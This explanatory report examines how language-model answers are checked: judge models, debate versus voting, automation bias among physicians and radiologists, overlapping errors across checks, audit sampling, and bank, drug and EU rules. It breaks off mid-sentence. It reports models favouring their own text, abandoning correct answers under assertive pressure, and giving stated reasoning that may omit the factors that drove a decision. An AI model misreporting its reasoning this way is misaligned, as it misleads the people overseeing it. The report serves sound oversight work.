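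### How judge models go wrong

The graph-colouring and block-stacking results come from *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024). GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a second call to GPT-4 checked it, much as a judge model would. The main problem was that the second call rejected so many valid solutions that the system often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

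Judges also flag correct work as wrong. In the test of citation checks in legal briefs, GPT-5 missed some planted errors and raised many false alarms, so a law firm that let it rewrite citations on its own would risk introducing errors into correct ones.

A judge may also favour text like its own. Goel and colleagues found this even when the judge and the model it judged came from different developers. In Liu's test, a model that chose among its own solutions by scoring them usually did worse than a simple vote.

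Confident wording is harder to assess, because much of the evidence comes from conversations rather than from judges reading finished answers. *Are You Sure?*, a 2023 study, found that models perform worse when challenged with that question.

 

Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, cites studies in which weaker models deferred to more assertive ones and models abandoned correct answers when given invalid arguments. A model acting as judge has no earlier answer of its own, so it may react differently.

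A firm can test whether an answer's tone influences the judge model. It can take 100 wrong answers, write a hesitant and a confident version of each with the same content, and have the judge assess all 200 versions in separate conversations. If the judge accepts 20 of the hesitant versions and 35 of the confident ones, tone is affecting its verdicts. Repeating the test with right answers would show whether the judge also rejects sound answers because they seem unsure.

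### Debate compared with a vote

Du and colleagues introduced this kind of debate in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies of one model answered a question, read one another's responses and revised their own. Du and colleagues reported significant gains over a single model on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies, according to *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026).

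Part of the gain from debate comes from having more answers to choose from. Three models that each respond three times produce nine responses, so a fair comparison is a vote among nine independent responses. Du and colleagues tested debate on 100 GSM8K problems, and Huang and colleagues repeated the test with the same prompts on all 1,319. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with voting on seven sets of questions, and Ferreira and colleagues did so with 23 open-weight models.

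| Models and questions | One response | Debate | Vote | Responses in debate and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths (Huang) | 76.7% | 83.0% | 88.2% | 9 and 9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, seven sets (Choi) | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% | 15 and 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, seven sets (Choi) | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% | 15 and 5 |
| 23 open-weight models, four sets (Ferreira) | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% | 9 and 9 |

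In the rows from Choi and colleagues, the debate score is the best of nine versions they tried. Debate also used three times as many responses as the other method, but still scored lower. In the test by Ferreira and colleagues, the two methods were nearly equal in accuracy, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens because each model had to read the others' responses.

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

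Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They treat a model's belief as a tally of points for each possible answer. The model picks an answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the points. After each round, it adds one point for every answer it has seen, including its own.

Suppose three models each start with six points for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, 1.8 of their three answers are right. After one exchange, the expected share of points for the right answer is

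(6 + 1.8) / (10 + 3) = 0.6

The exchange makes some groups surer of the right answer and others surer of the wrong one, but the average stays at 60%. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. Voting on the first answers gives the right result 64.8% of the time. This falls to 64.6% after the exchange because the models have influenced one another.

This proof assumes that models count answers and ignore the arguments behind them. If a model can recognise a better argument, debate can raise average accuracy. Choi and colleagues found that average accuracy barely changed from round to round, which fits their assumption. But Ferreira and colleagues found that debate corrected more answers than it made wrong. In ten teams of different models, the first exchange raised accuracy from 84.6% to 87.2%, and later rounds did not raise it further.

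Mixing models didn't make debate better than a vote. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 88.4%, while a vote among nine independent responses from the same models scored 89.4%. An organisation that already has three answers may gain from one round of debate, but it can expect to gain at least as much from collecting six more independent answers.

Technical faults can make debate look worse than it is. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debates had exceeded the amount of text some models could take in. Fixing this moved debate from 1.8 points behind voting to about level. They also had to ensure that the scoring program read each model's final answer rather than one it had quoted from another model. Faults like these might explain part of a result from Choi and colleagues, in which Qwen scored 99% on simple arithmetic by voting and 67% after three rounds of debate.

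The results for medicine are mixed. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical exam questions, compared with 82.4% for voting. The scores are consistent with a set of 272 questions, which would make the gap five questions. Without roles, Llama scored higher on the same subject with voting (82.0%) than in any of the debates (at most 80.2%). Ferreira and colleagues found that assigned personas generally lowered accuracy, so a hospital shouldn't assume that calling one copy a cardiologist adds expertise.

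A lively debate between models doesn't mean they have checked an answer thoroughly either. Qian had GPT-5.6 and two open-weight models discuss 50 opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. With friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet the models' final choices matched their initial ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons. The questions had no right answers, so the study can't show whether the models were right to keep their choices. But it does show that telling models to challenge each other can add many objections to an audit log that rarely change the models' choices.

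### When a review is worth having

Review works best when it brings in information that the first model didn't have, such as a current document, the result of a calculation or the output of a program. In the study by Stechly and colleagues, feedback from a reliable checking program improved GPT-4's results in every domain. More detailed feedback often made little difference. GPT-4 kept most of the gain when it was asked the same question again, without criticism, until the program accepted a solution. For a drug dose, a calculator that rejects wrong totals may therefore be more useful than a model that writes long critiques.

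If no new information is available, the organisation can at least keep the first answer from influencing the review. Cai and colleagues describe Chain-of-Verification, in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions to test it, answers those questions separately and then revises the draft. For metformin, one question might be "What is the maximum daily dose at a GFR of 30 to 44?", asked without mentioning 2,000 mg. This can expose a mistake in applying a rule, but it won't help if the model has learned the wrong limit.

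A reviewer that is stronger on the task can also help. Cai and colleagues cite a test of program repair in which GPT-4 succeeded 33.3% of the time with its own feedback and 52.6% with feedback from people. In *Beyond ChatGPT*, Widyasari, Lo and Liao (2024) showed models another model's answer and let them keep or revise their own. On its own, GPT-4o located 12.2% more software faults than GPT-3.5. After seeing Llama 3 70B's answers, it located 16.2% more than GPT-3.5, while a vote among six models located 13.7% more. GPT-4o found only about eight more faults with Llama's answers than on its own, so chance may account for some of the gain.

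The strongest model overall isn't necessarily the strongest on a given task. In the same study, the small model Gemma 7B was the worst at locating faults but the best at deciding whether code had a security weakness. GPT-4o became 7% more accurate at that decision when given Gemma's answers. A bank should choose a reviewer by testing models on the kinds of cases it handles.

Some errors are also easier to spot than to avoid. Colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour is hard, but a short program can check a finished colouring perfectly by looking at each link in turn. GPT-4 did this check so badly that the share of colourings it got right fell from 16% to 2%, so a check that is easy for a program isn't always easy for a model. Where a fixed rule can do the checking, as with a total that must match its parts, the organisation should use the rule.

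Reviewers are also good at noticing missing items, but a better first prompt may make that review unnecessary. Huang and colleagues re-examined a writing task in which a model had to use 20 to 30 given words. Earlier researchers had reported that self-review raised coverage of the words from 44% to 67%, but their first prompt hadn't clearly said to include them all. With that instruction added, the first draft covered 81.8%, and self-review lowered coverage to 75.1%. A hospital that wants every discharge letter to list allergies should therefore say so in the first prompt, then have a program check that the section is there.

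## Human review and the combined error rate

People who review a model's answer often follow it even when it is wrong. Seeing the model's reasoning or sources helps mainly when reviewers can check them quickly, and a source that seems to support a wrong answer can make the error harder to catch. Successive checks tend to miss the same errors, so an organisation can't calculate its residual error (the share of passed answers that are wrong) from the separate detection rates and has to audit the passed answers instead.

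### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

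A randomised trial found a similar effect with a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. Doctors given the unaltered recommendations made the right diagnosis their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the recommendations with errors.

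That 14.4-point gap is an average over all six cases, but only three had wrong advice. If the errors didn't affect the other three, the gap on the cases with wrong advice was about 29 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did so, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still. Every doctor in the trial had the training, so the results can't show whether training reduces automation bias, only that training doesn't eliminate it.

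### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

In *Critical or Compliant?*, first published in November 2025, Park, Deng and colleagues tested whether readers notice faults in a model's stated reasoning. They had a model explain step by step why the behaviour in each of 400 scenarios was morally acceptable or unacceptable. Each scenario had an image and a short text. They left some explanations sound and put one fault into each of the others: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. They also varied the wording to sound hesitant, neutral or confident.

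Each of the 800 participants read one explanation. They reported whether it contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
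| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The first row gives the false-alarm rate and the other three give detection rates. A reader's approval multiplies the odds of a contradiction by 0.37 and the odds of a missing step by 0.72, according to the odds formula in the first section. Reading the explanation therefore does little to filter out omissions. Readers who missed a fault agreed with the verdict almost as much (4.08) as readers of sound explanations did.

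Confident wording made readers less likely to report an error. They reported one in 50.4% of hesitant explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. These percentages appear to include the sound explanations, because they are all well below 58%, the average detection rate for the three faults. Part of the drop may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that readers of confident explanations also missed more real faults.

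The participants were online workers judging moral questions, which often have no clear answer. A pharmacist checking a dose can compare it with a known limit, and would probably catch more contradictions and inventions than the participants did. Omissions may be just as hard for the pharmacist to catch, because nothing in the text draws attention to them.

### Citations and ratings from other models

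In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors use citations. They built CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether each passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

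In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which citations looked supportive. A physician who already finds an answer convincing may judge its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

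The paper's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions and that the physicians reached the right answer in 31 of those, or 34%. The physicians also reached a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians scored with its help. *AI Consilium* (2026) lists randomised trials in which physicians using a model likewise didn't automatically do better than the model alone. But CORA was tested on exam-style questions for which it had found enough relevant text, so it might do much worse on real patients.

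In another trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

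The same group also saw a note about ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, so the trial can't show how much the rating contributed. The errors were also easier for the three rating models to catch than many real ones would be, because researchers planted them and the models had no particular reason to share them. When ChatGPT makes an error of its own, the other models may have learned the same wrong fact and turn the light green.

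### When explanations are cheap to verify

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations can reduce automation bias if checking them takes less work than doing the task. They propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading the explanation is as much work as solving the problem, many people will just accept the answer.

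In five studies, 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, where the explanation saved more work, people accepted fewer wrong answers with an explanation than without one. They also accepted fewer when the explanation was easier to follow or when a right answer paid more.

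This suggests showing the reviewer the shortest evidence that could prove the answer wrong. For the metformin patient with a GFR of 38, that is the row of the product information giving a limit of 1,000 mg for a GFR of 30 to 44. A doctor can compare it with an answer of 2,000 mg in seconds, whereas reading a page of reasoning about kidney function takes longer than looking up the limit.

Sources can work in the same way. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented model. The researchers varied whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation or clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer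 when its explanation contradicted itself.

This result is compatible with Chanda and colleagues' result. A source helps if the reader can see that it doesn't support the answer, but it can mislead if it covers the right subject and only appears to support the answer.

A study of radiologists seems at first to show that step-by-step reasoning helps people catch errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases. The radiologists were randomly assigned to work without a model or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the group without a model and 7.2 points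 higher than that of the group that saw only a diagnosis.

The paper credits the reasoning with helping radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but its figures give little support for this. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning adopted it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the diagnosis with only a brief text adopted it 25.0% to 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the text was correct. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (in 80% of cases, compared with 75%), which accounts for some of the gain. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats, the reasoning had no significant effect.

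Visual explanations didn't help clinicians much in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who saw predictions from a systematically biased model were 61.7% accurate. Accuracy was 63.9% with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Two checks in a row

Suppose 100 of a model's answers are wrong, and an organisation has two checks that each catch 60% of wrong answers when used alone. The first check leaves 40. If the misses of the two checks are unrelated, the second catches 60% of those 40, and 16 remain. If the second catches only 20% of what the first missed, 32 remain. In general,

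errors remaining = errors at the start × (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂)

where *d*₁ is the first check's detection rate and *d*₂ is the second check's detection rate on the errors that the first one missed.

Testing the checks separately can't distinguish the two cases. In the second case, the second check catches 8 of the 40 errors that the first check missed and 52 of the 60 that the first check caught, so its overall detection rate is still 60%. To find *d*₂, the organisation has to run both checks on the same set of known wrong answers and count how many get past both.

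If these 100 errors are among 1,000 answers, and each check independently flags 5% of the correct answers, then 4.5% of the answers left unflagged by one check are wrong. A second check lowers this to 1.9% if the two checks' misses are unrelated, but only to 3.8% if their misses overlap enough to leave 32 errors.

Checks built on similar models tend towards the second case. The errors that pass the first check are the ones its model has trouble detecting, and a similar model will probably have trouble with them too. For example, two models that have learned the same wrong dose limit for a drug will both approve the wrong dose, and two that retrieve the same misleading web page may both accept it as support.

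If 32 errors remain, the correlation between the two checks' misses is about 0.67, close to the error correlation Liu found between samples of one model. At the lower correlation Liu found between models from different developers, 27 errors would remain, still far more than 16. Liu's models were solving problems rather than checking answers, so an organisation's own figure could be quite different.

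People and models also share some weaknesses. Park and colleagues asked six models to find the faults they had planted for their human readers. Depending on the model, they found 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 30% to 68% of the missing steps. Suppose that of 100 flawed answers, half contain a contradiction and half have a missing step. A model that catches 80% of the contradictions and 40% of the missing steps will leave 40 errors, 30 of them missing steps. If a person then reviews these and detects errors at the rates Park and colleagues measured for human readers, about 21 will remain, 18 of them missing steps. If the person's misses were unrelated to the model's, about 18 errors would remain in total.

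The human reviewer adds more here than a similar model would, but most of the remaining errors are still omissions. In the test by Park and colleagues, prompting the checking model to look specifically for omissions raised its detection of missing steps to 90%, but the model then also flagged half of the sound explanations. For standard documents, a program that compares the answer with a list of required points would be a better second check.

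### A reviewer who knows the earlier checks have passed

If a model is wrong 10% of the time, a person who reads every answer will encounter an error in about one answer in ten. If two checks reduce the error rate to 1.9%, that falls to about one in 52. At five minutes per answer, that is more than four hours of careful reading per error. The argument from Vasconcelos and colleagues implies that the reviewer then has less reason to make the effort. Two green ticks on the screen may also lead the reviewer to think someone else has already done the checking.

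The experiments above didn't test reviewers who knew that earlier checks had passed, so the size of this effect is uncertain. But it could cancel out the benefit of an extra check. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors when reading carefully, but only 30% after seeing that two checks passed. If one check leaves 40 errors and the reviewer doesn't see its result, 16 errors remain after review. If a second check reduces the 40 errors to 32 but the reviewer sees that both checks passed, about 22 remain.

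As a precaution, the organisation can hide the results of the earlier checks until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. This doesn't remove automation bias. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues recorded their own answers before seeing CORA's, and in 17 of the 48 decisions where they were right and CORA was wrong, they still changed to a wrong answer. But the record lets the organisation see when a reviewer gave up a right answer. The organisation can also add known errors to the queue to measure the reviewer's detection rate, as long as it removes them before anyone acts on them. The rate is worth measuring because people aren't always effective and consistent reviewers of AI output, as AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, points out.

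### Auditing the answers that pass

An organisation can directly measure the error that remains after all its checks by having experts judge a random sample of the answers that passed every check and counting the wrong ones. The experts should reach their own answers from the original records and sources before they see the model's. Otherwise, automation bias can affect the audit as well.

Suppose the experts find no errors in 300 answers. This doesn't show that the residual error is zero, because a small error rate can easily produce a clean sample. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* answers is

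P(no errors) = (1 − *r*)^*n*

If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and any higher rate would make it smaller. An audit of this size would therefore find at least one error more than 95% of the time if the true rate were above 1%, so the organisation can take 1% as a 95% upper bound.

A shortcut known as the rule of three gives nearly the same result. When an audit finds no errors, the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 answers, 0.5% for 600 and 0.1% for 3,000. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It does not apply if the experts find any errors. With one error in 300 answers, the upper bound is about 1.6%, and with three it is about 2.6%.

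The audit would also show whether the checks tend to miss the same errors. In the earlier example, an organisation that assumed the misses were unrelated would expect a residual error rate of 1.9%, or about six errors in 300. If the true rate is 3.8%, the experts will find about 11.

The bound assumes that the experts catch every error. If they catch only 80%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 gives an upper bound of about 1.25% instead of 1%. The sample also has to be random. Auditing only the answers that staff complained about will overstate the error rate, and auditing only the short ones may understate it.

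An average can hide a high error rate in a small group. If only 15 of the 300 answers concern patients with severe kidney disease, finding no errors in those 15 still leaves an upper bound of about 18% on the group's error rate. A hospital particularly worried about these patients should draw a separate sample of 300 answers about them.

### Errors accepted and answers escalated

Stricter rules let fewer errors through but send more answers to a person (escalation). The table continues the example of 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, with two checks that miss some of the same errors. It assumes that the checks' false alarms are unrelated.

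| An answer goes to a person if | Answers escalated | Wrong answers that pass | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks flag it | 54 | 48 | 5.1% |
| The first check flags it | 105 | 40 | 4.5% |
| Either check flags it | 156 | 32 | 3.8% |
| Always | 1,000 | 0 | – |

Moving from the second row to the third catches eight more errors and adds 51 answers to the reviewers' queue, or about six more reviews for each extra error caught. Whether this is worth it depends on the harm an error can do. A hospital may accept six more reviews to stop one wrong dose, while a bank may not accept them to correct a formatting mistake in an internal summary. An organisation can use different rules for different kinds of answers.

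Escalation also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Under the third rule, reviewers receive 68 wrong answers. If they correct 80% of them, about 14 stay wrong. Adding the 32 that passed gives about 46 errors in the 1,000 answers, even if the reviewers introduce no new ones. Sending everything to a person could leave more errors than the table suggests, because tired reviewers with a longer queue may catch a smaller share.

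### Measuring again after a change

An audit's result applies only to the model version, checks and mix of questions it covered. A new version may make fewer errors overall, but they may be harder to catch. It may also be worse at one part of the job, as when GPT-5.4's citations supported its sentences less often than GPT-5.2's did. If a hospital audited 300 answers about adults and then starts using the system for children, the 1% bound doesn't apply to the children's doses. Changes to the prompt, the document collection or a checking model also call for a new audit.

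Answers can vary even when the organisation hasn't changed anything. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored repeated answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and one abandoned a previously coherent answer. A test on a single day could have missed these failures. Chanda and colleagues chose a model that a clinic can run on its own computers partly because the clinic can then keep it at a fixed version, which they argue isn't possible with models available only through a supplier's service.

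An organisation can run a fixed set of questions with known answers every day and audit a small random sample of real answers every week. The daily test takes little work and will quickly show a large change. The weekly audit will also pick up changes in the questions. At 25 answers a week, the organisation has audited 300 after 12 weeks, and if none contains an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%. If the model changes after six weeks, the count starts again, and 150 error-free answers from the new version give an upper bound of 2%. To get back to 1% sooner, the organisation has to audit more answers each week after the change.

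## What regulators and courts require

Regulators and courts hold a person or an organisation responsible for a wrong answer, whichever tools produced or checked it. As of December 2026, none of the main rules for banks, drug makers and lawyers accepts a model's written explanation as proof of how it reached a decision, or treats a second model's approval as independent validation. But some of these rules are drafts, some exclude language models, and most don't mention model explanations or approval by a second model.

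### Which rules cover language models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases its strictest duties on a system's purpose. The high-risk purposes include judging a person's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and helping judges research the law. Many medical devices that contain AI are also high-risk. A lawyer's own research and a bank's summary of a company's credit file aren't on the list, so these duties don't cover much of the everyday work that professionals do with chatbots. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

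US banks followed SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on the risks of relying on models, from 2011 until April 2026, when three federal regulators replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can act on its own. The footnote leaves each bank to choose controls for these systems under its general risk management. The guidance isn't enforceable, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old guidance. Any bank that applied SR 11-7 to its chatbots no longer has model risk guidance that covers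 them.

The regulators plan to fill the gap. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators would soon ask for information on banks' use of generative AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

On 4 November, the OCC published a framework for its own examiners that covers generative AI. The OCC calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the framework creates no new requirements and sorts uses into four illustrative risk tiers. The lowest tier is for tools under full human control that handle no sensitive data, and the highest is for partly or fully autonomous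 systems that can seriously harm customers or the bank. A simple program that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with drafting.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the agencies' umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

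The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model is wider than the American one because the output can be qualitative, so a system that writes credit summaries may well fall within it. SS1/23 has no separate rules for language models.

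For medicines, the main American text is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers AI that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't cover drafting a regulatory submission, as long as this doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. So it applies when a company uses a model to identify side effects for reporting, but not when a model polishes the wording of a report. It doesn't ban language models or set special rules for them.

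This guidance still appears to be a draft, which is how the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page described it in mid-2026. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. In January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency released ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which the FDA (2026) presents as a foundation for good practice, not as binding rules.

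The EU's draft on drug manufacturing is much stricter. *Annex 22*, from PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectors, would allow a model in critical work only if the same input always gives the same output. It adds that language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", meaning good manufacturing practice applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Because the draft names language models, the exclusion would apply even if a company turned off a model's randomness to get repeatable answers.

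The draft annex's ban on language models in critical manufacturing may not survive. EMA (2026) records that drug companies asked in February for permission to use them under a risk-based framework. EMA held a workshop on the annex on 30 June and 1 July, and was still considering a consultation that suggested support for allowing them. PharmTech (2026) still described the annex as a draft in mid-August. A manufacturer planning a new system has to allow for either outcome.

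### Does a saved explanation explain the decision?

Some suppliers present step-by-step output as a way to satisfy regulators. Hampshire (2026), in *What is Chain of Thought prompting*, makes this case for Global Relay, whose software monitors bank staff's messages for misconduct. The model summarises a message, lists possible signs of wrongdoing, interprets them, looks for concrete evidence and gives a risk rating. Hampshire argues that these steps give regulated firms greater explainability. The article mentions the main US and UK financial regulators, but it cites no rule under which the steps count as an explanation and gives no evidence that they reflect what determined the rating.

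The steps can still help a compliance officer. If the model cites a trader's promise to "keep this off email", the officer can open the message and see whether those words are there. This checks the evidence for the rating, but several rules call for an explanation of how the system produced the rating.

US credit law comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its main reasons or how to get them. The official commentary requires those reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

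In the earlier example, a bank's model recommends refusing a loan because the repayments are above the bank's limit. If the applicant's postcode was also one of the main factors, a refusal letter that mentions only the repayments would be inaccurate, even though the bank could have refused the loan for that reason alone. A model's stated reasoning can leave out such a factor, so the bank can't safely copy that reasoning into the letter without testing the system.

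When a loan officer makes the decision, the commentary instead requires the reasons to relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the officer reviewed. An officer who checks the income, recalculates the repayments and applies the bank's policy can give reasons based on that review as the bank's own. This would be harder to defend if the officer only clicked "approve" on the model's recommendation.

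European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court decided that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

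The case concerned a credit score, but a bank can also follow the court's suggestion with a language model. It can change the income or length of employment in an application, run both versions (several times each for a language model) and report the results. This comparison would be better evidence of what affected the decision than the model's own explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives a right to people who suffer certain harmful effects from a decision based on a high-risk system. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and for the main elements of the decision. In the loan example, the bank would have to tell the applicant that a model recommended refusal, what the loan officer then did, and that the repayments exceeded the limit. The model's saved reasoning might help with the last point, but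 it doesn't cover what the officer did. The Act doesn't address whether an organisation may use the model's own text as its explanation. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it is less clear when people can start to rely on it.

Article 13 serves the organisation that uses a system, not the person affected. The supplier must make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output, and provide instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain the output. A supplier could list step-by-step reasoning as such a feature. If the reasoning often omits what influenced the answer, a careful supplier would also list that as a limitation.

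Bank examiners put more weight on records than on narratives. In the OCC's framework, the ability to explain or trace an output is one of several factors that affect a system's risk. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions among the suggested controls. Three federal agencies had already asked banks in October whether they could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which cites Reuters.

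To reconstruct an action, a bank needs the records required to audit any model's answer, plus the name of whoever approved the action. The model's reasoning alone would leave out most of what happened.

Annex 22 describes a different kind of explanation. During testing, the system should record which features of the data contributed to each decision, using methods such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input moved the result. Someone then reviews whether those features make sense. For example, a camera system might reject a vial because of a crack in the glass or because of a reflection from a lamp. Both rejections could be correct on the test images, but a system that relies on the reflection will fail when someone moves the lamp. A written explanation may not reveal this problem, because it may name the crack even when the system relied on the reflection.

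Because a model's conclusions can be difficult to understand, the FDA's draft asks the company to describe how it built and tested the model, including the data, training method, results and known limitations. The draft doesn't call for an explanation of each output. A drug maker that buys a language model from another company may not be able to obtain much of the information the FDA asks for.

### Does a second model count as independent validation?

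In most of these rules, validation means testing whether a system works well enough for its purpose, usually before anyone relies on it. A second model that reads each answer is part of the working system, not a validation of it, and the organisation has to test it along with the first model.

The Federal Reserve's guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the right expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. A second language model might produce useful criticism, but it has no standing in the bank, and the guidance refers to individuals. SS1/23 similarly requires independent validation that provides effective challenge to how a bank develops and uses its models. Neither text addresses whether another language model could do this work, and the Federal Reserve's guidance excludes language models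 altogether.

The American guidance gives comparison between models a smaller role. When a model's theory is hard to assess, a bank may find it more practical to benchmark the model against others. The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with later outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid their loans. Repayment records can show that two credit models were both wrong, which benchmarking them against each other may miss.

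It also warns about risks that build up across several models, including "reliance on common assumptions, data, or methodologies". It was written with conventional models in mind, but the concern applies directly to a panel of language models trained on much of the same text, which often give the same wrong answers. A bank that presents three such models as three independent checks should expect an examiner to ask how often they fail on the same questions.

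The FDA's draft shows how a truly separate check can lower the risk of relying on AI. It rates that risk by two factors: how much the decision depends on the model, and how serious a wrong decision would be. The agency gives two invented examples:

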